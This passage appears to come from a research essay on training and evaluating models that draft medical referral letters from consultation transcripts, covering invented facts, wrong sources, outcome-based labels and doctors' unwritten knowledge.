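The most useful missing experiment would be to train the same model twice on the same consultations, once with the doctors' original letters as references and once with the cleaned versions. Comparing the number of invented facts in new letters from each run would show how much harm the hidden facts do.

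### Hard cases

A source can turn out to be wrong. For example, a patient may say he takes no blood thinners, and the hospital may later discover that he does. If the medication list in *x* includes one, the policy can detect the conflict and should get credit for doing so. If nothing in *x* contradicts him, a letter that repeats his statement deserves full credit, especially if it attributes the statement to him. The evaluator should still use the hospital's record to count such errors, because a high rate means the product needs better inputs.

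Labels based on later events are harder to reconcile with a restricted judge. The forecasts that Turtel and colleagues scored against such events still pass the procedure, because each one states a probability. A referral letter could include a separate probability, such as the chance that the clinic will find cancer, to be scored against what the clinic finds, while a source-grounded reward scores the text. None of the clinical projects described earlier tried this combination.

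Experts also rely on knowledge they never write down. Some of it concerns the profession in general, such as what a specialist wants to read first, and a policy can learn this from many examples. In another experiment by Bou and colleagues, the policy always received the same general instruction, to write a believable research abstract, but all the real examples were biomedical. By the end of training, nearly all of its abstracts were biomedical too, and they still covered varied topics.

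Other unwritten knowledge concerns a single case, such as the doctor's impression that the patient looked ill. A model that has only the transcript cannot learn this from any number of examples. A second doctor who reads only the transcript can help separate the two kinds of knowledge, because she will share the first doctor's professional habits but not the first doctor's impression of the patient. If the impression matters for the referral, the best remedy is for the doctor to say it aloud during the consultation, so that it becomes part of *x*.
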